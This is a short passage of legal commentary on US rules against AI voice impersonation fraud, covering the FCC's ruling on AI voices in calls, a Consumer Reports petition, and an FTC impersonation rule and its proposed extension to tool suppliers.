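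The FCC's ruling on AI voices in calls won't make fraudsters ask for consent, but it gives regulators a simpler case against bulk callers, because they don't have to prove that the message was deceptive. The ruling is less legally secure than it was, because the Supreme Court held in 2025 that federal trial courts don't have to follow the FCC's interpretation of the Telephone Consumer Protection Act. A judge could now decide that a conversational AI's voice isn't "artificial", though that seems unlikely given the ordinary meaning of the word.

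Consumer Reports' *Petition to the FTC and state Attorneys General* (2025) calls on the FTC to ban the impersonation of individuals and to hold companies accountable when they "knowingly facilitate fraud". An FTC rule in force since 2024 already covers people who pose as businesses or government agencies. The commission proposed extending it to individuals that year, but doesn't appear to have finished doing so. Posing as someone's grandson to steal money is already a crime, so the extension would mainly make it easier for the FTC to recover money for victims. The proposal also covered companies that supply tools they know, or have reason to know, will be used for impersonation. A company that only asks users to tick a box would face greater legal risk under such a rule than one that can produce a matching consent recording.
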